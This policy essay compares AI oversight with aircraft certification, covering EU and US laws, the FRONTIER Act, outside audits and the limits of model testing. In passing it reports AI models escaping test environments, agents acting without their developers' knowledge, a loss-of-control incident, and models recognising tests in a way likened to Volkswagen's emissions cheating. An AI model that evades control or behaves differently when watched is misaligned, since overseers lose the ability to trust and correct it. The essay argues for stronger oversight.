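The MAX returned to service in the United States after 20 months. MCAS now compares both sensors, and pilots can overpower it. A law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the employees who act for it, forbids managers to interfere with them, and makes manufacturers disclose more about systems that can move the controls by themselves. These reforms mainly concerned design, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped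 production and sent more inspectors to the factory.

Regulators have to delegate some work to the manufacturer when it understands the product best, and that is even more true of AI than of aircraft. In certifying the 737 MAX, the regulator depended on Boeing to tell it when the design had changed, and had no reliable way to find out for itself.

### Who checks AI developers

Neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires government approval before a developer releases an AI model. Existing and proposed checks differ greatly in legal force.

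| Measure | Legal force | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding | In force; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Binding if passed | Pending in Congress |
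| White House accord | Voluntary | Signed; first deadline on 31 December 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models had to answer extra questions about their safety duties.

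Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that one of those duties is to have outside experts test the model. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed reports, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

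The Commission therefore still depends heavily on what developers tell it, as the FAA did with Boeing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that criticizes this dependence in the case of the most demanding duties. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify for itself how much computing power a developer used and how its models performed in tests.

It is also unclear whether the law covers a model still being tested, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the law covers only models already on the market, so the companies may challenge the official's reading in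 court.

Aviation law regulates testing. An American prototype needs an experimental certificate before its first flight, and its crew must test it over water or thinly populated land. An equivalent AI rule would regulate the test environment before anything escaped from it.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours. These laws mostly require developers to give officials and the public more information, and do not require the state to approve a model. Illinois's SB 315 is closely related, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill that would override parts of all three laws.

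### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced that bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the House of Representatives in July. It would create a new post in the Commerce Department to oversee AI security, and place developers in three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report when it deploys the model, and report serious safety incidents to the government.
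- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed it.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to its unredacted records at any time.

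The auditor would check whether a company followed its framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. The verifier would judge whether the precautions were good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an emergency order.

The bill would also cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack better than the AI Kill Switch Act would, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even during a test. It exempts only deception that a developer deliberately tried to provoke in an evaluation.

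Boeing's delegated inspectors worked for Boeing. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, but the developer would still hire them and might prefer a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out not to meet the standard. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had not carried out, so it would have a good reason to report problems in writing.

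The bill's standard is much vaguer than aviation's. Precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, neither of which is easy to measure. A developer could therefore justify a greater danger by predicting greater benefits, whereas the FAA does not tolerate more frequent wing failures in an especially useful aircraft.

Fathom, which supports the bill, sees the lack of a fixed test as an advantage because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than legislation. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods had become obsolete. This is a sensible way to deal with tests that quickly become obsolete, provided that officials can recognise when one has.

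*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the website LessWrong, points out that the government could raise the computing threshold but not lower it as training methods become more efficient.

The bill's future is uncertain. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Trahan published an outline on 19 November that would keep stricter state laws, but no new bill text had appeared a week later. Lau and colleagues report that she may proceed without Obernolte, and that her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats will control both houses from January, which makes a stricter bill more likely to pass, but it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override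 a veto.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes the wider argument about state laws. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, warned that inconsistent rules burden small businesses in particular. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states need to be able to respond to new risks, and that even three years without that power would be "a lifetime in AI". Schruers's point is a weak argument against audits that apply only to companies spending at least $1 billion on AI.

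### Promises to accept outside checks

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that commits the companies to four layers of checks. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists these as controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that enforces any corrections. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

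After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. By that date they also "will aim to" have the board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. But the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can take action against businesses that deceive consumers. A company that advertised its compliance but secretly skipped the audits might therefore be in legal trouble, whereas one that openly left the accord probably would not.

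Evaluators embedded in a company could see more than an annual auditor. Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators this kind of access, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot from even a few days of inside access.

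The nuclear industry has a stronger form of outside inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant and moves them after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff. The plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them. An AI developer that invites an evaluator can end the arrangement, and is most likely to want to do so when the evaluator finds a serious problem.

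None of these measures is a type certificate. The closest proposal, from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would require high-risk AI systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government test facilities before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). She had not introduced it as a bill by late November, and it would require a test that can show a model is safe.

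### What tests of AI models can measure

METR measures a model by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, a limit the best models had already reached.

Longer tasks would help only for a while. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow in a year from 16 hours to 128, or about three working weeks. METR would then need many tasks of that length, and skilled people would have to spend weeks on each to establish how long it takes. A wing test, by contrast, remains useful for decades because the forces on a wing hardly change.

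Passing many tests also doesn't rule out rare dangerous failures. If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without a dangerous failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the developer then launched 30,000 agents, as many as 90 could still fail. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Developers can run three million tests more easily than Boeing can fly a billion hours, but the results apply only to situations like those tested.

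Aircraft engineers avoid this problem by calculating the risk from the failure rates of the parts, but a single weight in an AI model has no failure rate. The computation in each layer is well understood, but nobody can use it to calculate how often the whole model will deceive someone.

Regulators do not rely on a measured failure rate for aircraft software either. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft need. Regulators instead check how programmers wrote the software. For the most critical programs, the manufacturer must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests of that code. Nobody can do this for a model's weights, but a developer can do it for much of the ordinary software around a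 model, such as a program that records an agent's actions or decides which files it may open. Regulators could begin by certifying that software.

Unlike a wing, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. In one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, although it does not prove that the model behaved differently.

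Volkswagen programmed about 11 million diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while it lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. An AI model may also learn to recognise tests, without anyone intending it. A similar remedy applies, which is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Developers of hosted models have the records to do this, and an outside evaluator would need access to those records.

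### Building better tests from accidents

Early aviation had no mature tests either. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. Its manufacturer had repeatedly pressurised a section of the cabin to check for metal fatigue, and the section lasted far longer than an aircraft would need to. But engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which accidentally made it more resistant to fatigue.

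A Comet airliner broke up near Elba in January 1954. The fleet stopped flying, then resumed in March before anyone had found the cause, and a second Comet broke up two weeks later. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Because of their findings, later airliners had to pass better fatigue tests.

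This suggests that AI regulation need not wait for perfect tests. But investigators could learn from the Comet because they had the wreckage, another aircraft to test, and the authority to find out what had happened. The equivalents for AI would be logs that agents can't alter, saved copies of the model and its test environment, and an investigator with a legal right to examine them, whereas METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI's invitation.

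Investigators would also have to share what they learned with every developer, so that a warning did not stay inside one company as United's did in 1974. Developers would have to report near misses from internal tests as well as harm to outsiders. They would also have to report how many agents they had run, because ten incidents in 100 runs are much more alarming than ten in a million.

Regulators could then relax restrictions as the evidence improved. Until 1985, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case one engine failed. The FAA then allowed two hours, and in 1988 three, for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable. Aircraft qualified for the three-hour limit only if their engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 hours. A regulator could similarly limit how long an AI agent may work without human review, and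 extend the limit only when the developer's record justified it.

AI models change much faster than aircraft, which complicates applying aircraft-style certification to them. An airliner type may fly for decades, while developers often replace a model within months, and the new model may fail in new ways. Heavy use partly makes up for a model's short life, since a popular model can handle more sessions in a week than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime. A developer can learn a lot about common failures from those sessions, but very little about rare ones.

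The method also depends on early failures doing limited damage. The Comet crashes killed 56 people, and others could learn from them. If an AI failure could kill millions, regulators could not wait for one to happen before improving their tests. They would have to learn from near misses.
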